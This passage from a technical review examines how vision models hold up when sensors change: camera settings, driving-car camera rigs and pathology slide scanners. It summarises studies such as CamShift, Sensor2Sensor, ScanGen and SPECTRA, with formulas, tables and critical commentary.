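Changing the camera settings also worked better than changing the network. With automatic exposure, ResNet-18's accuracy was 39.2% on ImageNet-ES and 13.1% on the printed pictures. Three methods that adjust a network to its incoming images lowered the ImageNet-ES accuracy to between 30.7% and 34.2%, and raised the accuracy on printed pictures to 20.0% at most. Lens, which changes the camera settings instead, reached 73.8% on ImageNet-ES and 34.6% on the printed pictures.

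Baek and colleagues report that taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds, while taking only the 18 with the fastest settings requires 0.16 seconds, which they describe as fast enough for real-time use. These figures are the sums of the exposure times, so they exclude any delay in changing settings or reading out the images. Dropping the slow exposures barely lowered scores on the screen, but on the prints it lowered EfficientNet-B0's score from 39.6% to 31.4%, because long exposures help in dim scenes. Even in 0.16 seconds, a car at 60 kilometres per hour moves 2.7 metres, so the photographs would no longer show the same scene.

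The team calls Lens camera-agnostic because its procedure doesn't refer to a particular camera. That describes the design fairly, but the two datasets don't test the claim because they vary settings and lighting, not the make of camera.

*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies pictures by matching them with written labels. CLIP classified 87.6% of the original pictures correctly, but only 49.0% of the ImageNet-ES photographs taken with automatic exposure. Digitally varying the colour and brightness of those photographs did not help, and it lowered accuracy with most of the adaptation methods tested. Lens raised CLIP's accuracy to 82.5% on ImageNet-ES, and from 37.7% to 61.1% on the prints.

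Im and colleagues then selected photographs by a criterion other than confidence, keeping those whose internal features in the network have means and variances closest to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Their method makes digital variants of each photograph it keeps, discards the most uncertain predictions and takes a vote among the rest. Its accuracy was 87.9% on ImageNet-ES, about the same as on the originals, and 67.3% on the prints. The best combination of Lens with another method reached 84.9% and 65.2%. Part of the gain probably comes from voting over several photographs, which protects against one confident mistake. The team recommends the method for still scenes, such as those in security footage and inspection.

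### Why mounting matters to a top-down map

Many driving systems combine the images from several cameras into a top-down map of the surroundings, with other vehicles marked at their true distances. For a level camera at height h, a point on flat ground at distance Z appears

v = f·h / Z

pixels below the horizon. Suppose a network learned with f = 1,000 and a camera 1.6 metres up. The wheels of a car 20 metres ahead then appear 80 pixels below the horizon. With the camera at 1.1 metres they appear 55 pixels below it, and a network that still assumes the old height puts the car at 29 metres. Tilting the original camera by 1 degree shifts the wheels by about 17 pixels, which puts the car at roughly 16 or 26 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

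A wider field of view means a shorter focal length, which makes objects look smaller and therefore further away. If a 90-degree lens replaces a 65-degree one, a car 30 metres away appears to be 47 metres away.

Detectors of this kind normally receive each camera's position and lens geometry, so in principle they could correct for changes in either. How well they do so depends on where they use the geometry. In forward projection, the network estimates a distance for every pixel, then uses the geometry to place the pixel's features on the map. The estimate comes from the image, so it still reflects the cameras used in training. In backward projection, the program calculates which pixels show each square of the map and reads their features, so moving a camera mainly changes which pixels it reads. A third group of detectors has no map and refines a list of candidate objects step by step, and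 the network can learn refinements that suit only one camera arrangement.

*Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Birds Eye View Segmentation* (Klinghoffer et al., 2023) used two networks and 36 simulated viewpoints, and found that small changes in a camera's height, tilt or direction greatly reduced the accuracy of top-down maps. Later studies cover more detectors and change a whole set of cameras at once.

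### From an SUV to a subcompact

Embacher and colleagues built the CamShift dataset in the CARLA driving simulator. It contains the same 850 drives filmed with the six cameras of a sport utility vehicle (SUV) and with the lower, more closely spaced cameras of a subcompact. The team trained six detectors on each version. They also tested a remedy that re-renders the SUV's recordings as the subcompact's cameras would have filmed them.

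| Detector | Method | Trained on subcompact | Trained on SUV | Trained on re-rendered SUV drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | backward projection, with memory | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| BEVFormer-S | backward projection | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVDet | forward projection | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| DETR3D | object list | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | object list | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | object list, with memory | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |

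*Scores are mean average precision in per cent. All tests use the subcompact's cameras.*

Changing the vehicle lowered scores by 18.5 points on average, but the two BEVFormer versions lost only 8 to 10 points and StreamPETR lost 35. StreamPETR scores better than DETR3D on familiar cameras but much worse on new ones, so a developer who compared detectors on one vehicle could easily pick the wrong one for a fleet. For objects the detectors did find, the position error rose by 0.34 metres on average. Memory of earlier frames did not help, presumably because each frame repeats the same error.

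Embacher and colleagues attribute the ranking to the three ways of using geometry described above. This is plausible, but DETR3D and the BEVFormers received larger images than the other three detectors, so image size could also have affected the ranking.

Some of the difference between vehicles comes from camera height itself rather than from testing on an unfamiliar camera. Detectors trained and tested on the subcompact averaged about 3.5 points lower than those trained and tested on the SUV, because other traffic blocks more of a lower camera's view.

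### Re-rendering the training data

For each drive, Embacher and colleagues train a neural network to reproduce all the recorded images from a three-dimensional model of the scene. The program can then render the view from a camera that was not used in the recording. It first renders the original view to check the quality. It handles moving vehicles separately, which requires labelled boxes around them. Training takes about an hour and a half per drive, so processing the 700 training drives one after another would take about 43 days.

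On average, re-rendering recovered 10.7 of the 18.5 points lost. The three object-list detectors recovered 70% to 82% of their losses, but the BEVFormers recovered only 13% and 23%, and BEVDet recovered almost nothing.

In a control experiment that helps explain this, the team also rendered the SUV's drives from the SUV's own cameras, keeping the viewpoint the same, and trained on those images. BEVDet's score fell from 44.2% to 24.6% on the original images, although it reached 38.3% when the test images were rendered too. It evidently adapts to the look of rendered images, which cancels whatever it gains from the right viewpoint. BEVFormer lost 4.9 points in the same test, about half of what it lost from the change of vehicle. Re-rendering therefore helps when the loss from the new viewpoint is much larger than the loss from imperfect images, and better rendering should help more detectors.

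The method needs only the new vehicle's camera positions and no images from it, so the new cameras are unseen but have a known specification. However, each new vehicle requires another round of rendering and training.

CamShift is simulated, and real drives are harder to reconstruct. NVIDIA offers developers a workflow that renders real drives through a new vehicle's cameras, with more than 1,500 reconstructed scenes of about 20 seconds each. This makes the approach practical to try, but NVIDIA's product description is not evidence of accuracy on a real second vehicle.

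### Fourteen camera arrangements

*Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to 14 camera arrangements, or rigs. Its benchmark, Plentiful CARLA Camera Rigs, replays the same recorded traffic in 115 simulated scenes for each rig. Nine rigs differ in many ways at once, with 4 to 10 cameras mounted on an SUV, a sports car, a fire engine or a heavy lorry. The other five are copies of the first rig, R1, with one thing changed: the cameras' directions, positions, field of view (90 degrees instead of 65) or number (6 or 10 instead of 8).

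The team trained four detectors on single rigs and tested them on the others. For a detector trained on rig i and tested on rig j, they report the relative loss

loss(i → j) = [ mAP(i → i) − mAP(i → j) ] / mAP(i → i)

where mAP is mean average precision. Three of the four detectors, BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR, collapsed almost completely when the field of view differed from anything in training. Fast-BEV and PETR also did badly on the fire engine and the lorry, whose cameras sit unusually high and far apart. BEVFusion and BEVDet transferred better when trained on the four rigs numbered R6 to R9, which mix narrow and wide lenses.

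These results are rougher than CamShift's. Even on familiar rigs, the detectors averaged only 9% to 16% mAP, so small absolute changes become large relative ones. The formula also compares scores on two different rigs, and some rigs capture less of the scene. In CamShift, BEVDet's relative loss from SUV to subcompact is 33%, but even a detector trained on the subcompact would score 5% below the SUV figure. The part of the loss caused by the rig itself is probably larger between a rig with ten cameras and one with four. The benchmark also leaves out BEVFormer, the detector that held up best in CamShift.

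Bader and colleagues trained BEVFusion on a mixture of six rigs, keeping the total amount of data the same as for one rig. On three unseen rigs, it scored 38%, 71% and 48% below detectors trained on those rigs. The mixture was a better training source than the average single rig, but no better than the best one. Because the total was fixed, each rig supplied few examples, so a larger mixture might do better.

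### Two measures of camera geometry

Testing every pair of rigs is expensive, so Bader and colleagues propose two measures that need only the cameras' positions, directions and fields of view. Rig Variance describes how varied the cameras within one rig are. For cameras i and j, it adds up three differences,

D(i, j) = λ_t · distance/(largest distance in the rig) + λ_r · angle/180° + λ_f · (difference in field of view)/180°

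and averages D over all pairs. The weights λ set how much each difference counts. Take a car with one camera in the middle of each side, 4 metres apart front to back and 2 metres left to right, all with the same lens. If every weight is 1, the distances contribute 0.62 and the directions 0.67, so the Rig Variance is 1.29.

Bader and colleagues find that detectors tend to score lower on rigs with high Rig Variance. However, the measure does not reflect a rig's overall size, because it divides by the largest distance in the rig. Enlarging the whole arrangement from a small car to a fire engine does not change the value.

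Rig Contrastive Distance compares two rigs. It pairs each camera in one rig with a camera in the other so that the total difference is as small as possible, then averages over the M pairs and adds a penalty for unequal numbers of cameras:

distance = α · (1/M) Σ [ λ_t · shift + λ_r · turn + λ_f · change in view ] + (1 − α) · |N_A − N_B| / max(N_A, N_B)

The predicted relative loss is this result multiplied by a constant K. The team fits α, K and the weights to each detector's losses on R1 and its five variants, so predicting a new detector's loss requires first testing it on all six.

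The change of vehicle in CamShift illustrates the formula. The number of cameras, their directions and their lenses stay the same. If the shorter car brings both ends in equally, each camera moves by about 0.68 metres. With the values fitted for BEVDet (λ_t = 2.43, α = 0.679, K = 0.232), the distance is 1.12 and the predicted loss is 26%, compared with an actual loss of 33%. For PETR, the predicted loss is 44% and the actual loss is 68%. The formula puts the two detectors in the right order but underestimates both losses, which fits the team's warning that the measure ranks rigs better than it predicts scores.

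### How well the distance ranks difficulty

Bader and colleagues judge the ranking by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Detector | Rigs used for fitting | Other rigs | Other rigs, without field of view | Other rigs, without position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| BEVFusion | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
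| PETR | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Fast-BEV | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

The distance ranks transfers reasonably well for three detectors on rigs it was not fitted to. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.72 means that it picks the harder of two transfers about three times in four. That is accurate enough to decide which rigs to test first, but not to skip testing any of them.

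Fast-BEV is the exception, perhaps more because of the fitting than the measure. Its fitted weights are all exactly 1, which suggests that the fitting program never changed them from their starting values. When the team fitted one set of weights to all four detectors together, Fast-BEV's correlation rose to 0.59, and the other three were between 0.68 and 0.74.

In the last two columns, removing position makes almost no difference for BEVDet and BEVFusion, while removing field of view ruins the ranking. This contradicts the team's conclusion that changes in camera position matter most. The team bases that conclusion on position having the largest weight, but the weights multiply quantities in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Only PETR depends mainly on position, and it was also one of the detectors whose performance dropped most when cameras were moved in CamShift.

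Nobody has yet shown that the distance works outside simulation. Bader and colleagues fitted and tested it in one simulator, and they say it does not account for factors such as lens distortion, colour differences and hardware faults.

### Lens and mounting parameters from real dashcams

*Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, adapts recordings to suit the perception model instead of adapting the model to new sensors. It converts video from a single dashcam into what a Waymo vehicle's eight cameras and lidar might have recorded at the same place. The purpose is to test driving software on rare events, which dashcam owners are more likely to save and share than ordinary drives.

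Training needs dashcam videos paired with full vehicle recordings, but such pairs hardly exist. The team therefore reconstructs about 100,000 real ten-second drives in three dimensions and films each reconstruction with virtual dashcams. Each virtual dashcam gets a random focal length, image centre and set of distortion coefficients typical of cheap wide-angle lenses. It also gets a random mounting position, to cover different vehicles and places on the windscreen, and small rotations to imitate careless installation. The ranges for these values were measured from real dashcams. This is domain randomisation applied to real scenes instead of invented ones. The renderings are best close to where the vehicle's own cameras were.

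To test the conversion against known answers, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 three-second recordings from a real camera on the front-left bumper of their own vehicle. The generated images were closer to the real ones than those from the other methods they adapted for the task. This is an easier case than a stranger's dashcam, and the comparison measures how realistic the images are, not how well a perception model does on them. The conversion also has to invent whatever the dashcam did not film. A forward-facing dashcam does not film a motorcycle behind the car, so a converted drive can test how software reacts to the view ahead, but not whether it would have noticed the motorcycle.

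## Pathology slide scanners: the same tissue on different machines

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from a slice of tissue a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, mounted on a glass slide. The slice is almost transparent, so a laboratory first dyes it, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Many hospitals now scan their slides, and software can grade tumours or predict mutations from the scans. The same slide can be scanned on a second machine at any time, so slides allow a much better controlled test of sensor shift than street scenes do.

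### How a slide scanner makes an image

A slide scanner is an automated microscope. It shines light through the slide, photographs one small magnified area at a time, and joins the photographs into one image. At the common 40× setting, a pixel covers about 0.25 micrometres, so a piece of tissue 15 millimetres square fills 60,000 by 60,000 pixels.

Before any processing, the brightness of a pixel in colour channel c (red, green or blue) is roughly

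x_c = Σ L(λ) · T(λ) · S_c(λ), summed over wavelengths λ

where L is the spectrum of the lamp, T is the fraction of light that passes through the tissue, and S_c is the camera's sensitivity. Only T belongs to the slide. Two scanners with different lamps or camera chips therefore record different pinks from the same eosin.

A strong objective lens keeps only about a micrometre of depth in focus, less than the thickness of the slice, so two scanners that focus at different depths also produce different pictures of the same nucleus. The maker's software then adjusts colour and sharpness and compresses the file, which discards some fine detail. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, point out that different makes dominate different regions, with Hamamatsu strongest in Asia and Leica and Philips in America. A program that works badly with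 one make could therefore lead to worse care in regions where that make is common.

### Scanning a slide twice

When a slide is scanned again on a different machine, the cells, dyes, folds and dust stay the same. This gives paired images of the same tissue from real sensors, and most driving studies lack such pairs. Rescanning cannot show the effect of a different laboratory's staining, because the tissue is already stained.

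*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) gave an early sign that detectors perform worse on scanners they were not trained on. Aubreville trained a standard detector to find dividing cells in breast tumours and scored it by F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) for TP correct detections, FP false alarms and FN missed cells. The average F1 was 0.683 when training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner. However, each scanner was used on different tumours, so the study did not compare the same tissue across scanners.

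Some scanners apparently produce images that are harder to segment, so a low score on one scanner need not mean that a model transferred badly to it. *Mind the Gap* (2022) trained networks to outline tumours, and all of them did worst on a scanner called CS2, although every training set included images from it. Training on several scanners did not eliminate the differences in performance between them.

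### Stable rankings and shifted probabilities

Most recent pathology programs start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on huge numbers of mostly unlabelled slide images. It acts as an encoder, turning each small tile of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding. A smaller network then combines the embeddings into an answer for the whole slide. Developers usually leave the encoder unchanged, so the smaller network has to compensate for any trace of the scanner in the embeddings.

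Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, tested 14 encoders, one of which had been trained only on ordinary photographs. They scanned slides from 384 breast cancer patients at a Stockholm hospital on five devices: two from Grundium, one from Philips, and two units of the same Hamamatsu model. For each encoder, they trained classifiers on 825 American cases from a public collection to predict tumour grade and the status of three markers that guide treatment. They then tested the classifiers on all five sets of Stockholm scans.

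AUC stayed largely stable across scanners, although most encoders did somewhat worse at grading with one of the Grundium devices. The embeddings changed much more. Thiringer and colleagues took each slide's average embedding from one scanner and found the nearest one from another scanner. Between a Grundium and the Philips, the nearest embedding came from the same slide 81.8% of the time with the encoder CONCHv1.5 and 25.8% with Phikon-v2. The two Hamamatsu units matched almost perfectly with every encoder, although Virchow separated them slightly. This supports treating a new unit of a familiar scanner model as a mild change.

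The predicted probabilities also shifted systematically between scanners, which AUC does not measure. For example, if scanner B lowered the log-odds of every slide, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1 compared with scanner A, the AUC would be the same on both. But a program that flags a tumour as high grade when its probability is above 0.5 would, on scanner B, miss the tumours that had probabilities between 0.5 and about 0.73 on scanner A.

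| Patient | High grade? | Probability, scanner A | Probability, scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 2 | yes | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 3 | yes | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 4 | no | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 5 | yes | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 6 | no | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 7 | no | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 8 | no | 0.08 | 0.03 |

*Invented figures.*

The program's probabilities rank the patients in the same order on both scanners. Of the 16 pairs of one high-grade and one other patient, 15 are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.94 either way. With scanner A, the program flags all four high-grade tumours and raises one false alarm, but with scanner B it misses patients 3 and 5. Since the patients are the same, the average probability can match the true share of high-grade tumours on at most one scanner.

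In this example, lowering the threshold to 0.27 on scanner B would restore every decision. A hospital could find that threshold by rescanning old slides on its new machine. If the shift differed from slide to slide, no single threshold would be enough.

Thiringer and colleagues measured how often the predicted class changed with the scanner by Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

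Agreement between scanners, measured by kappa, ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on one marker to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on another. If half of all predictions were positive, two scanners would agree on about 70% of patients at a kappa of 0.4 and 93% at 0.85. CONCHv1.5 and its predecessor were the most consistent encoders overall, but not the most accurate. Larger and newer encoders were not reliably more consistent. The study covers one kind of tissue from one hospital. One of its four authors owns shares in the company Stratipath, and another works there.

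The ranking of encoders may not carry over to other tasks. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of sarcomas (cancers of bone and soft tissue) and conditions that resemble them, trained classifiers on 112 cases from one of three scanners and tested them on Aperio scans. CONCHv1.5 lost accuracy when the training slides came from another make of scanner, while UNI-v2 lost little. Thiringer and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they compared embeddings. UNI's newer version was among the encoders whose embeddings changed most between scanners. Their classifiers were trained on cases from dozens of hospitals, which may partly explain the difference.

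At least one product gives stable probabilities across scanners. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* evaluates a program that detects a genetic feature of bowel cancer. On the same slides from two scanners not used in training, the AUC was 0.88 both times, the scores had a correlation of 0.98, and the average difference between them was 0.01. Three other approaches to the same task were less consistent, including one with a correlation of 0.70. A patient very close to the threshold could still get a different result from each scanner.

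### The coefficient of variation

Carloni and colleagues, who work at the Korean company Lunit, studied a harder task: predicting from a stained slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. They scanned 323 specimens on six devices, two from Leica and one each from Hamamatsu, 3DHistech, Philips and Roche. They measured disagreement between the scanners by the coefficient of variation (CoV), averaged over M specimens:

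CoV = (1/M) Σ σₘ / |μₘ|

Here μₘ and σₘ are the mean and standard deviation of the program's outputs for specimen m across the scanners. The outputs are logits (log-odds), so a logit above 0 means a probability above 0.5.

Suppose one specimen gets logits of 1.2, 0.9, 1.5, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 on six scanners. The mean is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.29 and the CoV is 0.29. All six results are positive. If every logit were 0.85 lower, the scanners would disagree by exactly as much, but the mean would be only 0.15 and the CoV would rise to 1.9. Two of the six results would be negative.

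Giving borderline specimens more weight makes sense, since their results change most easily. But the CoV grows without limit as the mean approaches zero, so a few specimens can dominate the average. The CoV can also fall when the scanners agree no more closely than before. Adding 1 to every logit in the first example would halve it to 0.14.

### The ScanGen loss

To reduce the disagreement, Carloni and colleagues put a small network h between the unchanged encoder and the part that combines the tiles. They trained it with a loss they call ScanGen, which uses two scans of specimen m, from scanners 1 and 2, and a scan of another specimen n from scanner 1:

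loss = (1 − α) · d(m₁, m₂)² + α · max(0, r − d(m₁, n₁))²

The distance d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two outputs of h. The first term pulls scans of the same specimen together, and the second pushes scans of different specimens apart until the distance between them is at least r. With α = 0.15 and r = 1, two scans of the same specimen at a distance of 0.4 add 0.136 to the loss, and scans of two different specimens at a distance of 0.3 add 0.074.

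If the loss did not push different slides apart, h could reduce it to zero by giving every slide the same output. Thiringer and colleagues found a similar problem in the encoder trained on ordinary photographs. Its embeddings moved least between scanners, but only because it placed all slides close together, and it was among the worst at matching a slide to its rescan. Contrastive training on simulated touch sensors needs different contacts in each batch to avoid the same problem.

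The ScanGen loss uses paired scans, which need no diagnoses. The team applied it to pairs from 54 specimens while training the mutation classifier on 1,144 slides from public collections, then tested the classifier on 224 other specimens.

| Encoder | AUC, without ScanGen | AUC, with | CoV, without | CoV, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
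| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| Gigapath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

The CoV fell with every encoder, by 8% for Gigapath and 69% for Phikon. The gains in AUC are small for 224 specimens, but AUC did not fall anywhere in the table, which is reassuring. These models average the embeddings of all tiles. When the team instead let H-Optimus-0's classifier learn which tiles to weight most, the CoV was 0.251 without ScanGen and 0.224 with it. Learned weighting alone therefore lowered the CoV about two-thirds as much as ScanGen had in the averaging model.

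The models in the table were trained on pairs from all six test scanners, so their results show robustness to new specimens on scanners seen in training. Only a further experiment, in which ScanGen used fewer scanners for training, provides evidence about unseen scanners. Training on three scanners improved agreement across all six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five.

The variety of training scanners mattered as well as their number. The best combinations always included a Hamamatsu scanner and Leica's GT450, while the worst most often paired the GT450 with Leica's AT2. A network trained on two scanners from the same maker probably learns less about how images can differ.

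These runs still mix seen and unseen scanners. With three scanners in training, only three of the 15 possible pairs of test scanners consist of two unseen ones. Each scanner added to training also turns an unseen test scanner into a seen one, so the score would probably rise even if performance on the remaining unseen scanners did not improve. Separate scores for the unseen scanners would have shown whether it did.

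### SPECTRA and held-out scanners

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) changes the encoder itself, so that one adapted encoder can serve many tasks. Its method, SPECTRA, adds weights totaling less than 5% of the encoder's size and trains them on PLISM, a public dataset.

PLISM contains images of slides that each hold slices of 46 human tissues. The slides were stained with 13 variants of the usual dyes, and each was scanned on seven scanners, giving 91 images. *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models* describes how these images were aligned patch by patch. Images that differ only in scanner show the same slices. Images with different stains show neighbouring slices, which have the same structure but not exactly the same cells.

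At each training step, SPECTRA picks 900 tissue locations and two combinations of scanner and stain. For each tile from one combination, the encoder has to find the tile of the same location among the 900 from the other. All 900 candidates come from the same scanner and stain, so their colour cast does not help to find the match.

The team adapted seven encoders, keeping two scanners and three stains out of training, and then tested whether each encoder could find a tile's match among 256 candidates. Across scanners, the encoders' success rates ranged from 0.752 to 0.978 before adaptation and from 0.991 to 0.997 after it. Across stains, they ranged from 0.560 to 0.830 before and from 0.883 to 0.931 after.

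The scores across scanners are nearly perfect, but the test is easier than it sounds. Training and test used the same tissue locations, so the encoders had been trained to tell these same tiles apart. Of the 73 image pairs in the reported average, 30 compare two training scanners on a held-out stain, and only 13 compare two held-out scanners. Both held-out scanners, a Leica GT450 and a Hamamatsu S210, came from makers whose other scanners were in the training set, so a scanner from a new maker would be a harder test.

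On 38 tasks from other datasets that involved classifying whole slides or cases, average AUC rose for all seven encoders, by 0.009 to 0.038. However, calibration got worse for four of them, as measured by expected calibration error. This measure groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share that were right. If a classifier is 90% sure about 100 images and gets 80 right, the gap is 10 points. For three of the four encoders, the average error rose by more than the variation between training runs. Much of the increase came from one small breast cancer dataset. Because this measure compares probabilities with the truth, it cannot show whether the adapted encoders give the same patient different probabilities on two scanners, which is the problem Thiringer and colleagues found.

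Accuracy on one large set of tumour images also fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by about 5 points. The SPECTRA team suggests that the encoders may have stopped using traces of the source hospital as a shortcut, or may have lost some useful biological information. Training treats neighbouring slices as identical, which could teach an encoder to ignore small but real differences between them.

### Subtracting the scanner's shift

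*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) plots embeddings of PLISM tiles from each scanner and shows clouds of similar shape in different places. The paper interprets this as a sign that changing the scanner adds a nearly constant offset to the embeddings. If the offset were exactly constant, a program could measure it once and subtract it.

Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, tested such corrections on 48 slides, each with ten aligned regions scanned on five devices. Some tests used scanners that they had kept out of all training and selection. Their own method corrects a region using the other nine from the same scan. It matches each of the nine to similar tissue in a bank of images from a reference scanner and records the difference between the embeddings. A map learned from earlier rescans uses the typical difference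 to predict the shift in the remaining region's embedding, and the method subtracts that shift.

| Encoder | Test scanner | No correction | Average shift subtracted | Hou and Huang's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost40M | used in training | 18.7 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Prost40M | held out | 18.7 | 15.9 | 13.9 |
| DistillPath | used in training | 17.6 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| DistillPath | held out | 17.6 | 15.8 | 14.7 |

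*Average distance between embeddings of the same region on the test scanner and the reference scanner. Lower is better, and the scales of the two encoders are not comparable.*

If slides from the test scanner were available for training, subtracting that scanner's average shift worked as well as Hou and Huang's more elaborate method. Subtraction removed 39% of the distance for one encoder and 21% for the other, so a constant offset is a large part of the shift but far from all of it. For a held-out scanner, the average shift is unknown, so the simple correction has to use the average over the other scanners. Hou and Huang's method did better in that case, removing 26% and 16% of the distance for the same two encoders.

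When Hou and Huang replaced the nine regions with regions from unrelated slides on the same scanner, the method kept more than 90% of that improvement. A hospital could probably calibrate a new scanner with any slides it had recently scanned on that machine.

The method infers the shift from nine regions of ordinary tissue, not from a known reference like the ball pressed into a touch sensor. Unusual tissue could therefore distort the result, just as a change of job skewed the robot's estimate of its gain from past forces. Hou and Huang measured only distances between embeddings, and they say that smaller distances do not establish better diagnoses.

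### Differences between hospitals

A hospital choosing an encoder will often find its robustness reported as a score from PathoROB, a benchmark by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. It uses slides from 34 medical centres and tests whether an encoder groups tiles by biology or by hospital. For each tile, it finds the nearest neighbours among the embeddings and counts two kinds:

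robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours of the same biological class from other centres, and OS is the number of neighbours of other classes from the same centre. Suppose a tumour tile from centre A has 11 neighbours: four tumour tiles from A, three tumour tiles from B, two healthy tiles from A and two healthy tiles from B. SO is 3 and OS is 2, so the index is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. The other six neighbours do not count, because they match the tile in both class and centre, or in neither. The benchmark adds up SO and OS over all tiles before dividing.

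According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), 20 encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and correcting both the images and the embeddings did not remove the loss of accuracy between centres. The gap between encoders can be wider on a single dataset. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026), a Caris Life Sciences report about its own encoder, lists Phikon-v2 at 0.019 and Virchow2 at 0.806 on one set of breast cancer slides. When hospital and biology conflict in that set, a tile's neighbours in Phikon-v2's embedding space are almost always from the same hospital.

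Differences between hospitals' images can cause wrong diagnoses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) traced errors in classifying cancer type to images of other classes from the same centre. If one hospital supplies most of the examples of a rare cancer, a classifier may associate the look of that hospital's images with the disease.

Centres also differ in surgical technique and in how laboratories prepare and stain tissue, so a low index does not show that the scanner is the cause. Staining may well matter more than the scanner. In the PLISM tests that Li and colleagues report, the encoder H-Optimus-0 placed the matching tile among the ten nearest tiles in 74% of cases when the scanner changed and 33% when the stain changed. Some of that difference arises because the differently stained samples are neighbouring slices, which do not contain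 exactly the same cells.

SPECTRA trained only on changes of scanner and stain, in tissue from a single institution, yet it raised Phikon-v2's average index from 0.470 to 0.836. The team used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so the final score is somewhat inflated, but choosing among a handful of checkpoints can hardly explain such a large rise. Scanner and stain together therefore seem to account for much of the hospital signal in that encoder, though the experiment cannot separate their effects.

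## How robustness to new sensors is tested and reported

A claim that a model works on new sensors is only as reliable as the test used to support it. Four test designs are common, and they differ in whether the sensors are real and whether the scenes stay the same.

| Test | Real sensors? | Same scenes? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-dataset test | yes | no | Total loss from new sensors, scenes and labelling |
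| Paired capture | yes | yes | Loss from these sensors on these scenes |
| Simulated sensors | no | yes | Loss from the sensor effects in the simulator |
| Field monitoring | yes | no | Whether results change in actual use |

Cross-dataset tests take little work because other teams have already recorded and labelled the data. But the datasets usually differ in more than the sensor, as the lidar datasets do, and the effects of these differences can cancel out. Suppose a new camera lowers a detector's score by 10 points, but emptier streets in the new dataset raise it by 8. The score falls by only 2 points, and the detector's developers may conclude that the camera hardly matters.

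Comparing a model with a reference model trained on the new dataset helps because testing both on the same images controls for scene difficulty. If the reference model scores 10 points higher, the original model's training data lacked something found in the new dataset, though the difference may be in the streets rather than the camera.

Paired capture takes the scenes out of the comparison, and it also needs fewer examples. Suppose a program classifies 200 tissue slides and gets 90% right with scanner A and 88% with scanner B. If the two scanners had each scanned 200 different patients, the difference of 2 points would have a standard error of 3.1 points. When both scan the same slides, only the slides with different results matter. If the program is right only with A on six slides and only with B on two, the standard error is

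√(6 + 2 − (6 − 2)²/200) / 200 = 1.4 points

An unpaired test would need about five times as many patients per scanner for the same precision.

A paired result holds only for scenes like those in the test. A noisy camera chip might lower a detector's score by 1 point in daylight and 15 at night, so pairs recorded on a sunny afternoon would miss most of the drop. Moving scenes are also hard to pair, since two lidars can't occupy the same spot on a roof at the same time.

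A simulator avoids that difficulty. Gamage and Donzella use one to test a model that predicts where surrounding vehicles will go. They run the model once on the exact positions of all vehicles and once on only those that a simulated sensor detects. For a sensor setting r and f future time steps, the error is

E(r) = √[ (1/f) Σ (y_exact − y_r)² ]

where y_exact and y_r are the two predictions for the same moment. The exact positions provide a baseline without any sensor, so the error comes from the sensor and the detection software. However, it measures agreement between two predictions, and the prediction from exact positions can itself be wrong. In their case study, a radar with a narrow horizontal field of view suited the model best. That finding applies to one prediction model and to simulated sensors in their standard positions.

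Field monitoring is the only test design that covers the sensors and scenes a product encounters in use. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration warns that a product's performance may change after it goes on sale, and that users may be less likely to notice if the process is highly automated.

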